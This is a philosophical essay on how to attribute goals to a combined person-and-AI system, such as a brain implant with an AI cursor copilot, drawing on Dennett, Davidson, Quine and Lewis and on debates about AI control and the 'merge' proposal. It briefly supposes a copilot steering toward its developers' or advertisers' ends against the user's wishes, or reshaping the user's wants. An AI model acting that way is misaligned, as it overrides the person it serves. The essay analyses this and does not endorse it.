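# Rival interpretations of the goals of a combined human-AI system

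## What it means to ascribe a goal to a person and an AI together

A brain-computer interface records activity in a person's brain and turns it into commands for a machine, often a cursor on a screen. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink. According to Vance's *The Merge*, the implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Some engineers now add an AI to these interfaces. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system, with no implant, in which an AI infers what the user is trying to do and helps move the cursor or a robotic arm.

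When an AI completes a movement that a person begins, an onlooker sees a single movement. People normally explain a movement by naming a goal, such as saying that a woman reached for a glass because she wanted water, but it is less clear what goal to name when two parties produced the movement together. A person and an AI are components of a composite system when they are coupled so closely that an observer can treat their joint output as one behaviour. An interpretation of that system assigns it beliefs and goals in order to explain and predict what it does. There may be one correct interpretation, or several may fit equally well, with no possible basis for choosing between them.

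### The cursor and the copilot

In this invented case, a paralysed person has an implant that detects only the beginning of an intended movement, little more than a rough direction. An AI, the copilot, uses that signal to move the cursor the rest of the way to one of two items on the screen, X or Y. The person wants X, and the copilot's developers trained it to favour X too. A trial like this, in which both components' goals favour the same option, is called an agreement trial. In 100 agreement trials, the pair picks X 80 times and Y 20 times.

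One interpretation is that the pair wants whatever the person wants, and that a noisy signal or a clumsy completion got in the way on 20 occasions. Another is that the pair wants whatever the copilot favours, and that the person's wavering signal pulled the cursor off course on those occasions. A third is that the pair has a joint goal of its own, some blend of the two, and failed to achieve it 20 times. The same 20 trials are errors under all three interpretations, but the goal that the pair failed to achieve is different in each.

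A policy is the full rule by which a system's inputs lead to its outputs, possibly with probabilities. The observer's best estimate of this pair's policy on agreement trials is "X with probability 0.8, Y with probability 0.2"; the rest of the policy, covering every screen that has not yet come up, is unknown. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how strongly the system wants it. Suppose the person's utility function gives X a 1 and Y a 0, and the copilot's does the same on these trials. A blend with weight *w* on the person and 1 − *w* on the copilot gives X the value *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 and Y the value 0, whatever *w* is. A continuum of joint goals, from the copilot's goal at one end to the person's at the other, therefore ranks the two items identically.

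Suppose each interpretation assumes that the pair errs in one trial in five. Each then gives the observed sequence of choices a probability of 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰. That is more than 200 million times the probability that a coin-tossing system would have produced it, so the observer has excellent evidence that the pair tends towards X. But the ratio of probabilities between any two of the three interpretations is exactly 1, and would still be 1 after ten thousand more agreement trials.

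### Four questions that are easy to run together

Someone who looks at this tie might conclude that the pair "has no real goal". The phrase could mean at least four things.

We may be unable to tell which interpretation is right only because we have too little evidence. In every trial so far, the two components' goals coincided, so it is unsurprising that the goals look alike. A conflict trial, in which the person wants Y and the copilot still favours X, might distinguish them. This is called underdetermination. The available evidence does not settle which interpretation is right, though there may be a fact that would. Similarly, a doctor may be unable to tell from a fever alone which of two illnesses a patient has, and so orders a blood test.

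Indeterminacy is the far stronger claim that no fact of any kind favours one interpretation over the other. Even an observer with the pair's entire policy, a complete record of the person's neurons and every number inside the copilot would find that both interpretations do equally well. The idea appeals to people who think that having a goal consists in being predictable from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But 100 tied trials show only that nobody can tell yet which interpretation is right. Showing that there is no fact to discover takes an argument about all possible evidence.

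Observers may also ascribe goals to different systems. One may mean the person, with the implant as a tool, another the pair, and a third the pair together with the company that retrains the copilot every month. They can name three different goals without disagreeing. The boundary can easily become unclear even in work on this subject. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying agency at the level of whole systems and rightly calls for clear boundaries. It defines an agentic system as a collection of agents interacting with humans and the environment, which seems to leave the user outside the collection. Yet it places only "other humans" in the environment, which seems to include the user in the system.

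The last possibility is that the pair is too disunited to have a goal at all, even though the person and the copilot each have a consistent ranking. For example, a person might rank three items X, Y, Z, and the pair might be shown two at a time. When X appears with Y, or Y with Z, the person's signal is strong, so the person's ranking decides. When X appears with Z, the signal is weak, so the copilot decides, and it favours Z. The pair therefore picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No utility function over the three items can describe these choices, because the number for X would have to be larger than itself. An observer could find a utility function that fits by counting "X when Z was on offer" as a separate outcome, but hardly anyone would recognise the result as a goal.

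Disunity comes in degrees. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no physical system fully maximises a utility function, because the computation is intractable. She calls machines that push towards a goal without fully maximising a utility function "pseudo-agents". Humans are also pseudo-agents at best. At the weak end, she imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house but would never look for a new way to do it. A person and a copilot could easily be like that, working reliably towards a goal on familiar screens but not on unfamiliar ones.

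Miehling and colleagues offer a test with more parts. They say a system has functional agency if it can generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes. Suppose the software swapped the positions of X and Y on the screen. The person might notice at once while the copilot kept steering to the old position, and whether *the pair* adapts would then depend on which of them prevailed. The test helps assess how far the pair works as a single system, but not whose goal it has, because in the systems that Miehling and colleagues describe, a human user supplies the task at the start.

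It matters which of the four someone has in mind, because the answers can differ. A pair may be tightly unified, with a boundary everyone accepts, and still have an underdetermined goal. A pair that chooses in circles among three items has no consistent goal over them, which is a definite fact about its goals rather than a case of indeterminacy.

### When one component's goals govern the whole

People who worry about such systems mostly want to know who is in charge. One way to make that question precise is to take the goal assigned by the interpretation that best explains the whole system's behaviour, and compare it with the goals assigned when the person and the copilot are interpreted separately. If the system's goal matches only the person's, the person's goals govern, and if it matches only the copilot's, the copilot's goals govern. If it matches neither, neither component's goals govern.

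This definition is attractive because it ignores who does most of the work. A person choosing between two items supplies at most one bit of information, while the copilot has to compute the cursor's entire path. The person can contribute very little and still govern the system, much as a taxi passenger does by choosing the destination.

However, the pair's goal can match the person's without the person influencing what the pair does. A copilot might learn the person's habits so well that it disregards the implant and pursues what the person usually wants. On an ordinary day, the best interpretation of the pair assigns it the person's goal, but if the person suddenly changed their mind, the copilot would act the same way. A defender of the definition can answer that the full policy includes days when the person changes their mind, and that the interpretation fails on those days. That seems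 right, but it means that the best interpretation has to account for what the pair *would* do, and an observer with a record of 100 trials knows only what it did in those trials.

Under this definition, any tie between interpretations is also a tie over who governs. In the agreement trials, the goal of the whole matches the person's goal and the copilot's equally well, so the record doesn't show who governs. If there were no fact about which interpretation is correct, there would be no fact about who governs either.

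### The proposal to merge with AI

That is awkward for a well-known proposal for how people might stay in control of AI, which Elon Musk, the founder of Neuralink, has promoted for years. Fortune (2017) quoted him as saying that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep an AI more capable than people from acting against their wishes. Musk explained his reasoning at more length in an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*).

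Musk suggested that humans may have a role as a "source of will". In his view, the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, which he associates with primitive drives, but it works largely to serve the limbic system. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that serves the other two. An AI could join that layer, and in a benign future it would be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". The obstacle is that people communicate slowly. He estimates that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day, which gives a fast AI little information to work from. He thinks implants might raise the rate by three to six orders of magnitude, perhaps more, and so "better align collective human will with AI". He did not claim that this was certain to work or would solve every problem.

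A faster channel lets more of the person's signal reach the AI. This helps if the AI already acts on the person's goals, but it does not by itself make the AI do so. Musk also describes the implant as a "generalized input-output device", which generates signals in the brain as well as reading them, so a faster channel could give the AI more ways to change what the person wants. In the cursor case, a better implant might raise the score from 80 hits to 99, but all three interpretations would fit either score equally well.

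The story about the cortex has the same gap. The claim that the cortex serves the limbic system is already one interpretation of a human being, and Musk himself did not stick to it. When Fridman objected that the will is more complicated than that, Musk conceded that there are "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals" and gave understanding the universe as one of his own. Later, explaining why engineers should delete more parts from a design than feels comfortable, he called the practice a "cortical override to a limbic instinct". If the cortex can override the limbic system, it is at least debatable whether the cortex serves it.

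Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also proposes merging, but with a different emphasis. The Debrief reports his argument that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that people should therefore want "one team". That sounds closer to a joint goal than to a human goal served by a machine. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI announced a stake in a brain-interface laboratory that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, and predicted that fast interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Interpreting intent is the copilot's job, and an observer of the agreement trials cannot infer intent from the pair's choices.

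### A dispute over "AI plus humans"

A short exchange on an internet forum shows how easily people misunderstand one another about the goals of a combined human-AI system. Grace's essay listed gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One was that "goal-directedness" is vague. Another was that AI agents may not be radically more capable than humans with AI tools, and that people may often give the job to the humans with tools when trust matters. She evidently assumed that such a combination would pursue the humans' goals.

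In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) gave a purely behavioural definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective comes about. An AI that only suggests plans for people to carry out does not itself ensure anything, but they wrote that the combined system of AI and humans is goal-directed in that case. They meant their argument for danger to cover such combinations, which Grace had treated as a counterweight to dangerous AI.

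A commenter objected that a human and an AI together can carry out the human's goals only if the human can control the AI, and that the reply therefore assumed a solution to the control problem. The commenter added that the word "reliably" also implies control.

The objection conflates whether a pair reliably brings about some objective with whether that objective is the human's. A pair can reliably bring about an objective that isn't the human's, as would happen if the cursor always went to whatever the copilot favoured. Under all three interpretations, the pair in the cursor case meets the behavioural definition of goal-directedness on agreement trials, provided that 80 times in 100 is reliable enough. The commenter was asking whose objective it is. The objection would count against a claim that the combination serves its human member, but Jenner and Treutlein had claimed only that it is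 goal-directed.

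## Dennett's intentional stance and two equally good interpretations of one agent

To work out whose objective a person and a copilot are pursuing, an observer needs a method for identifying a system's objective. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described one that people already use on each other all day. He also claimed that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. If he is right, the pair's goal in the cursor case is the one in the interpretation that best predicts their behaviour, but two interpretations may predict it equally well.

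Dennett held that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts a particular strategy of prediction can detect them. He intended this as a middle position between two views. On the first, having a belief is like carrying a virus, an internal fact about a person that outsiders make educated guesses about. On the second, it is like having style or talent, and whether a person has it depends on the interests of whoever is asking.

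### The physical, design and intentional stances

The most basic way to predict what something will do is from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. A cook takes this stance when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In principle it works for everything, but the calculation is usually impractical for anything complicated. From the design stance, an observer ignores what the thing is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails if the clock breaks, and predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

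An observer who takes the intentional stance first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. In chess, this rarely identifies a single move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

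Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. The observer should credit the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer trusts. People have familiar basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and they also want whatever they believe to be a means to those. Speech allows for far more specific desires, such as a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette, which nobody could infer from silent behaviour. The observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational and revises downward when she has to.

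These rules are hard to apply to the cursor pair. Suppose the person has read the labels on X and Y, while the copilot receives only their positions and a history of past clicks. Whether the observer should credit the pair with knowing what the labels say depends on whether the labels bear on its interests, which are what she is trying to find out. The same circularity arises with a single person, but there she can start from the familiar list of human desires. No such list exists for pairs, though she could start from the pair's purpose. The implant is there to help a paralysed person, which favours the interpretation that the pair wants what the person wants. But that is only a first assumption, which failed predictions could overturn. The purpose also depends on who built the copilot, since a company that designed it to steer users towards its advertisers would have given the same hardware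 a different purpose.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

The intentional stance seems to work on too many things. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could treat as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This interpretation correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett rejects it because the observer already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the interpretation added no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often lets an observer make predictions that would otherwise be impractical.

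The word "practical" suggests that goals might exist only for observers with limited minds. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from particle physics without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything. Dennett replies that they would be missing something real. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have moved his fingers differently on the telephone or used other words with the same effect on the market. All these variations are orders for the shares, but an observer who tracks only particles cannot see that they have this in common. On this view, observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

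In the cursor case, the counterpart to the lectern is the interpretation that the pair wants whatever it ends up selecting. This fits all 100 agreement trials, while "the pair wants X but errs one time in five" fits only 80. But the perfect fit is worthless, because nobody can use it to predict where the cursor will go next. The second interpretation is not yet secure either, because anyone could predict these trials just as well by noting that the cursor goes to X four times in five, without mentioning wants.

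*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter rule that deals with this. Under its "unity condition", an observer may ascribe beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, one stimulus and one movement cover every case, and a desire for food adds nothing. If it gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, the only thing its situations share may be that there is food to be had. Bennett uses the same rule to choose between goals. A monkey's warning cry might be meant to make its companions believe that a leopard is near, or only to make them climb a tree. To show that the monkey meant to produce the belief, an observer needs cases in which the cry would tend to produce the belief but not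 the climbing.

The observer would therefore have to see the cursor pair reach X from different starting points, with the icons rearranged and the person's signal taking different forms. That would justify speaking of a goal, but deciding whose goal it is would take conflict trials. Bennett allows that sometimes nothing settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, and he agrees with Dennett that in those cases there is no hidden truth of the matter.

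### Real patterns in 900 dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to spell out what the Martians miss. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but very useful points. He also argues that an abstraction is not worth taking seriously just because it is precise. His counterexample is "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is well defined but useless. A joint goal that gives the person a weight of 0.37 and the copilot 0.63 is equally well defined, and it could turn out to be useful like a centre of gravity or useless like the lost sock center.

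Dennett thinks the difference is whether there is a pattern for the abstraction to capture. To illustrate, he printed six frames of 900 dots, each made of ten rows of ninety. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars, and the printing program added random noise, more in some frames than in others. The least efficient way to transmit a frame is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. It is often shorter to send "five bars, with these exceptions". Ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900, so a frame with nine stray dots takes 90 bits plus a short description of the bars. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

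The saving shrinks as the noise grows. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in one of his frames, even an ideal code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits. In the noisiest frame, describing the bars saves nothing, and Dennett declines to say that the pattern is still there, even though he knows that the same program produced the frame. On his account, then, a pattern is not real just because of how the data were produced. By the same reasoning, X would not be the pair's goal just because developers trained the copilot to favour it.

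The cursor record passes the compression test. Listing 100 choices between two items takes 100 bits, while an ideal code based on X being chosen four times in five takes about 72. But the saving comes from the tendency towards X, which the rival interpretations share.

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown. Jones sees bars with a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he expects an error rate of only 5%. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, and that he is getting just as rich as Brown by placing more bets with a cruder rule. Both will make money if they allow for their expected errors when setting odds. Which pattern is better to use depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation is practical. Engineers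 make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. McAllister, writing about science in general, also starts from the fact that data contain many patterns, and asks how to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

Brown and Jones then interpret a woman called Ella. Each has an account of her beliefs, desires and intentions. The two accounts broadly agree, but they idealise her in different ways, so the men sometimes bet differently on what she will do next.

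In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones are often both right, which makes both accounts look good. Sometimes they make the same wrong prediction and attribute the loss to noise, which they had allowed for. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones, and if Ella has more than two options, both may lose. There may also be no pattern in who wins, so neither can use his losses to improve his account. Neither is ahead over the whole record, although anyone who saw a single contest would take it as serious evidence for the winner's account.

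The hardest case is one in which Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Suppose Brown is right. Jones can call the event noise, and Dennett insists that this is no more of an excuse than Brown's when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett grants that the evidence from Ella's last moments would sharply favour Brown, and that enough detail might have revealed the outcome earlier. But an observer can get that detail only by dropping down to the design or physical stance. Brown and Jones had both chosen to ignore such detail in return for easier predictions, and had accepted that some of their predictions would fail.

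An interpreter can still refute an account by showing that defending it requires absurd claims, such as that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. But Dennett argues that two accounts could survive all such tests, remain compact and reliable over the long run, and still disagree about crucial cases. No deeper fact would then determine which one described her real beliefs, and the observer would choose between them on practical grounds.

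Dennett argues only that such a tie is possible. He invents Ella's record, and his conclusion depends on Jerry Fodor being wrong that beliefs are structures in the brain. This leaves open how easily a tie could arise. Suppose Brown and Jones watch the cursor pair through 100 conflict trials, with ten items on the screen rather than two. Brown bets on the item the person wants, and Jones on the one the copilot favours. The cursor goes to the person's item 30 times, to the copilot's item 30 times and elsewhere 40 times, in no discernible order. Someone guessing at random would be right about 10 times, so both men have found a real pattern, though each counts the other's correct predictions as errors.

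A small difference in frequency would break this exact tie. If the person's item came up 32 times in every hundred and the copilot's 28 times, Brown's lead would keep growing, and by the standard of *True Believers* the more predictive interpretation would be the correct one. A tie could survive such a difference only if the less accurate account had some other advantage, such as the work Jones saved by using a crude rule for the dots. No fact determines how much accuracy a simpler rule is worth. But that kind of tie is less unsettling, because everyone can agree about which account predicts better and which is easier to use.

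A third observer could forecast better than Brown or Jones by giving the person's item and the copilot's item a 30% chance each. With an ideal code based on his forecast, recording the 100 outcomes takes about 277 bits, compared with 310 using either Brown's or Jones's and 332 using random guesses. His success gives him a reason to interpret two agents rather than one, but it doesn't show which of the two goals is the pair's. The pair has two obvious components, the person and the copilot, whereas Ella has no such obvious division.

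### Why Dennett rejects the comparison with temperature scales

Donald Davidson, another philosopher of interpretation, thought this kind of indeterminacy was almost trivial. He and Dennett both accept W. V. Quine's thesis that two different manuals for translating a language can fit everything its speakers do, and that no fact makes one of them the correct one. Davidson compares the manuals to two scales for measuring temperature. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal.

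Dennett considers the analogy with temperature scales flawed. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts any reading on one scale into a reading on the other, so nobody could win a bet by using Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Brown and Jones bet against each other, and no formula converts one man's prediction about Ella into the other's. They don't even agree on which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise.

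Some interpretations of the cursor pair differ only in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. One observer might give X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, and another might give them 50 and 10. Both rank X above Y, so no choice between X and Y could distinguish the two interpretations. The person's goal and the copilot's goal are also tied as interpretations, but they will lead to different bets as soon as a conflict trial comes up. Until then, the tie is simply underdetermination, unlike Ella's case, in which the observers have already disagreed many times and neither has done better.

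Dennett gives another example in a footnote. Two people agree exactly on how a machine will behave, but each describes it as a different computer that occasionally makes errors, and they disagree about which outputs are the errors. He says the question of which computer it really is has no answer. Two observers who knew the cursor pair's full policy but disagreed about which selections were mistakes would be in the same position.

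Dennett calls his view mild realism. He holds that the patterns exist whether or not anyone looks for them, while Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, thinks they exist only in the eyes of the beholders. Against Rorty, Dennett points out that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them. But he is less of a realist than Davidson, because he thinks two conflicting patterns can be equally real.

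### Whether a composite system resembles a healthy person or a confused one

Dennett thought in 1981 that the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations was "practically negligible" for human beings, though his later example of such a rivalry was a human being. He explained his 1981 view with a simple thermostat, which has a few states that an observer could call beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But someone could connect the same device to other equipment and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties those states to heat.

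Dennett then gives the device an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without changes to its internal organisation. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. People are far more richly connected to the world than this device is. Dennett credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking, where the longer a message is, the smaller the chance that someone will find two unrelated ways to decipher it.

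A pair that includes a human seems to have these advantages too. The person has senses, memories and a lifetime of interacting with the world, and may be able to tell the observer which item they meant to select. After a year of emails, games and shopping, the pair's record would be like a very long coded message.

But the person's links to the world don't automatically belong to the pair. In the enriched thermostat, the new senses all feed one organisation, whereas in the pair almost nothing the person knows gets past the implant, which transmits only a rough direction. Enrichment also mainly narrows what a system's states are *about*. It might show that the pair is choosing between letters from friends without showing whether it chooses by the person's preferences or the copilot's. McCarthy's comparison has a similar limit, because a longer message helps only if the whole message uses one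 key. If two writers with different keys took turns at random, a code-breaker with enough text might recover both keys, but couldn't decode the whole message with either one alone.

Dennett's remarks on cognitive pathology suggest a less flattering comparison for the combined system. When people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, he says, the intentional stance gives no clear, stable account of what they believe and want. He likens the problem to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. A stronger realist would say that the person still has definite beliefs that the observer cannot discover. Dennett disagrees, but he holds that when and why there is no fact of the matter is an objective question.

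Ella has two interpretations that work well, while a self-deceiver may have none. A pair whose person wants Y while its copilot steers towards X looks like someone at odds with themselves, as a self-deceiver is. But the pair with ten items on its screen is like Ella, because an observer can use either goal to predict it much better than chance. The pair that chooses in circles among three items is closer to the melted amplifier.

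The comparison with pathology has its own weakness, because the melted amplifier is damaged while the person and the copilot may both be working properly. The person is an intelligible agent and the copilot does what its training prepared it to do, so an observer who cannot interpret the pair as a whole can still interpret each part. It is less obvious that an observer could do this with a person who is deceiving themselves.

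The person's presence alone is therefore not enough to extend Dennett's reassurance about human beings to the pair. The amount of information that passes between the components matters more. The pair would be more like a single well-connected agent if the copilot could ask the person which item they meant and change course in response. When the copilot receives only a rough direction, the observer is interpreting two rich systems that share little information.

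### A separate stance for machines

Perhaps an observer should not interpret the copilot as she would interpret a person. Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* (2023) that neither the design stance nor the intentional stance suits a machine that interacts socially with a human. The design stance overlooks how rationally some machines choose their means. The intentional stance attributes too much to them, because the assumption of rationality does not hold outside the domain for which their makers built them. It also tempts people to treat a machine as a full moral agent, even though it makes little sense to blame a computer.

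Strasser and Wilby propose an "AI-stance" between the two. The human partner treats the machine as fully rational in choosing means to a given end, but as unable to compare or reconsider ends, which come from the designers or the user. They think this would also let people assign machines some moral responsibility within a limited domain, without treating them as responsible in the way adults are.

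In the cursor case, this would mean that the competing goals belong to the user and the developers. If the copilot has no ends of its own and serves whatever end the user supplies, the natural conclusion is that the pair's goal is the user's. But the developers also supplied an end when they trained the copilot to favour X, so the observer would have to choose between the two.

The proposal also covers only part of the composite system. Strasser and Wilby limit it to a machine that someone is interacting with, as distinct from one observed from outside. Someone watching the cursor observes the human and the machine together, and the human can certainly reconsider their ends. Strasser and Wilby deny machines that ability partly because they say it would require artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, which they thought unlikely in the near future.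 Even if that forecast held, a copilot that never reconsiders its ends could still pursue one that nobody chose, if its training left it with a preference for X that its developers did not intend.

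## Constraints that might choose between rival interpretations

Two interpretations that predict a system equally well might still differ in other ways, for example if one credits the system with sensible wants and the other with bizarre ones. Philosophers have therefore looked for constraints that an interpretation must satisfy besides fitting the behaviour, hoping that only one interpretation would satisfy them all.

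Philosophers usually study constraints through an exercise called radical interpretation. The interpreter begins with no knowledge of the subject's mind or language. She has to work out the subject's beliefs, desires and word meanings together from behaviour and circumstances alone, because behaviour never reveals any of them separately. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. Similarly, when the cursor pair selects Y, it may have wanted X and mistaken Y for it, or it may have wanted Y all along.

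### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's rain

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the exercise to Quine, who called his version radical translation. A translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language, who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She tries the word out in front of other things and notes when he agrees and disagrees. All his responses fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. She could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then his "yes" would fit both translations.

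Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we still accept that there are facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem. Choosing a complete theory of nature settles all the facts about trees, but two translators who accept the same theory can still translate the speaker differently. Quine thought that physical facts fix all the facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He still expected translators to choose "rabbit", since it makes conversation easier.

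The tie in the agreement trials is much weaker evidence of indeterminacy than the tie in Quine's rabbit example. A rabbit never appears without its parts, but the person and the copilot can come to favour different items, and their disagreement could break the tie.

Davidson allowed his interpreter slightly more evidence. She can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true, though not what it means or what he believes. If he holds "Es regnet" true whenever it rains nearby, he does so partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes about the weather. Davidson concludes in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory of interpretation has to specify meanings and beliefs together. The interpreter starts from the principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like hers. When it rains, he presumably believes that it is raining,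 so the sentence probably means that. She then checks this guess against his other sentences. She aims to make him intelligible, which sometimes means ascribing a false belief to him.

The principle of charity still leaves more than one interpretation open. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can say that the speaker means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that he means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that nothing in the world favors either reading, as long as the interpreter sticks to her choice. This troubled him no more than having two temperature scales, whereas Quine had concluded that there were no facts about meaning to describe.

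### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more information. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, his particles and how he would behave in other circumstances. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants, not how anyone could find out. In the cursor case, his interpreter would have the pair's full policy instead of a record of 100 trials, so a lack of evidence would not explain any remaining tie between interpretations.

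Lewis named six principles as constraints. He took them from what he called our common-sense theory of persons, the platitudes everyone relies on to understand other people. He excluded specialist scientific findings because he thought they would change the subject.

The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Lewis refined this to allow for Karl's circumstances. Roughly, Karl should reason from his evidence as we would from ours. His desires should come from basic values like ours, with some allowance for what he has learned, such as whether he has learned to like raw eel.

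Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, so that Karl's actual behaviour has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative. He used "behaviour" to mean physical movements, such as fingers following a certain path, rather than actions like signing a cheque.

The other four principles concern language:

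- The Principle of Truthfulness says that Karl's attitudes should include those of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. He wants to avoid shouting the word for a lion unless there is one, and he expects the same of others.
- The Principle of Generativity says that the meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- The Manifestation Principle says that his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason for secrecy.
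- The Triangle Principle says that his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech as behaviour like any other, and then what his words mean. Lewis's order suits the cursor pair better because most of its output is cursor movement.

Rationalization does not favour any of the three interpretations of the agreement trials, since the same 20 selections are errors under all of them. But how serious those errors are depends on whose behaviour they are. If the interpreter is interpreting the person, the behaviour is the signal the person produced, and the person may have acted rationally every time the copilot spoiled the movement. If she is interpreting the pair, the behaviour is the cursor's path, and every miss counts against the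 pair's rationality.

The language principles seem to favour the person's goal, because the person can say "I wanted X". Manifestation is the most promising of them, but Lewis stated it only for beliefs. He thought there should be a companion principle for desires but could not quite see how to formulate it. An interpreter must also decide whose words they are. If the person speaks aloud, the words are the person's, and the interpreter needs a reason to count them as the pair's. If the person types with the cursor and the copilot completes the words, "I wanted X" is itself a joint output and needs the same kind of interpretation as the selection it describes. Generativity and the Triangle Principle do not help choose between the three interpretations, because they concern how words get their meanings and how we report attitudes.

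### Charity towards the person, the copilot and the pair

The Principle of Charity is more useful, because it concerns what a system ought to want as well as how well its wants fit its behaviour. Suppose X is a message from the person's physiotherapist and Y is a game of chess. The person wants the game, but the copilot favours the message. Three interpreters apply the principle before anyone sees where the cursor goes.

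Anna is charitable towards the person. She identifies the person's goal by imagining their day, which included two hours of exercises, and deciding that in their place she would want to play chess.

Ben is charitable towards the copilot. Its evidence is the positions of the items and a history of clicks, most of them on messages. Ben thinks anything with this history would have good reason to steer towards the message, so he arrives at the copilot's goal. But charity helps him less than it helps Anna. Lewis treated Karl's training as a complication that might leave Karl with a taste for eel, but training produced nearly everything the copilot favours. Ben's charity therefore comes close to saying that the copilot favours whatever its developers trained it to favour.

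To apply the principle of charity to the pair, Carla has to ask what a person and a copilot together ought to want. She thinks they should usually do as the person wishes but give some weight to the person's health, so she attributes a blend of the two goals to them. Someone who thought a copilot should never have a say would apply the same principle and attribute the person's goal to the pair. Lewis accepted that charity relies on the interpreter's own opinions, and asked whether it would be better to use an opinion she doesn't hold. That reply is reasonable when the subject is a human being, because she can imagine being in the subject's place, but it is much harder to imagine being in the place of a pair.

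The three attributed different goals because they interpreted different subjects, not because any of them misapplied the principle. Quine began with a native speaker, Davidson with the speaker of a sentence and Lewis with Karl. Neither charity nor any of the other principles specifies which subject to choose. Even Lewis's data, which describe how Karl moves and what forces he exerts on his surroundings, presuppose a decision about where Karl ends. Leaving that decision unexplained is harmless when the subject is simply a man, but it is a serious omission when a machine partly controls the man's cursor.

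### How much indeterminacy Lewis accepted

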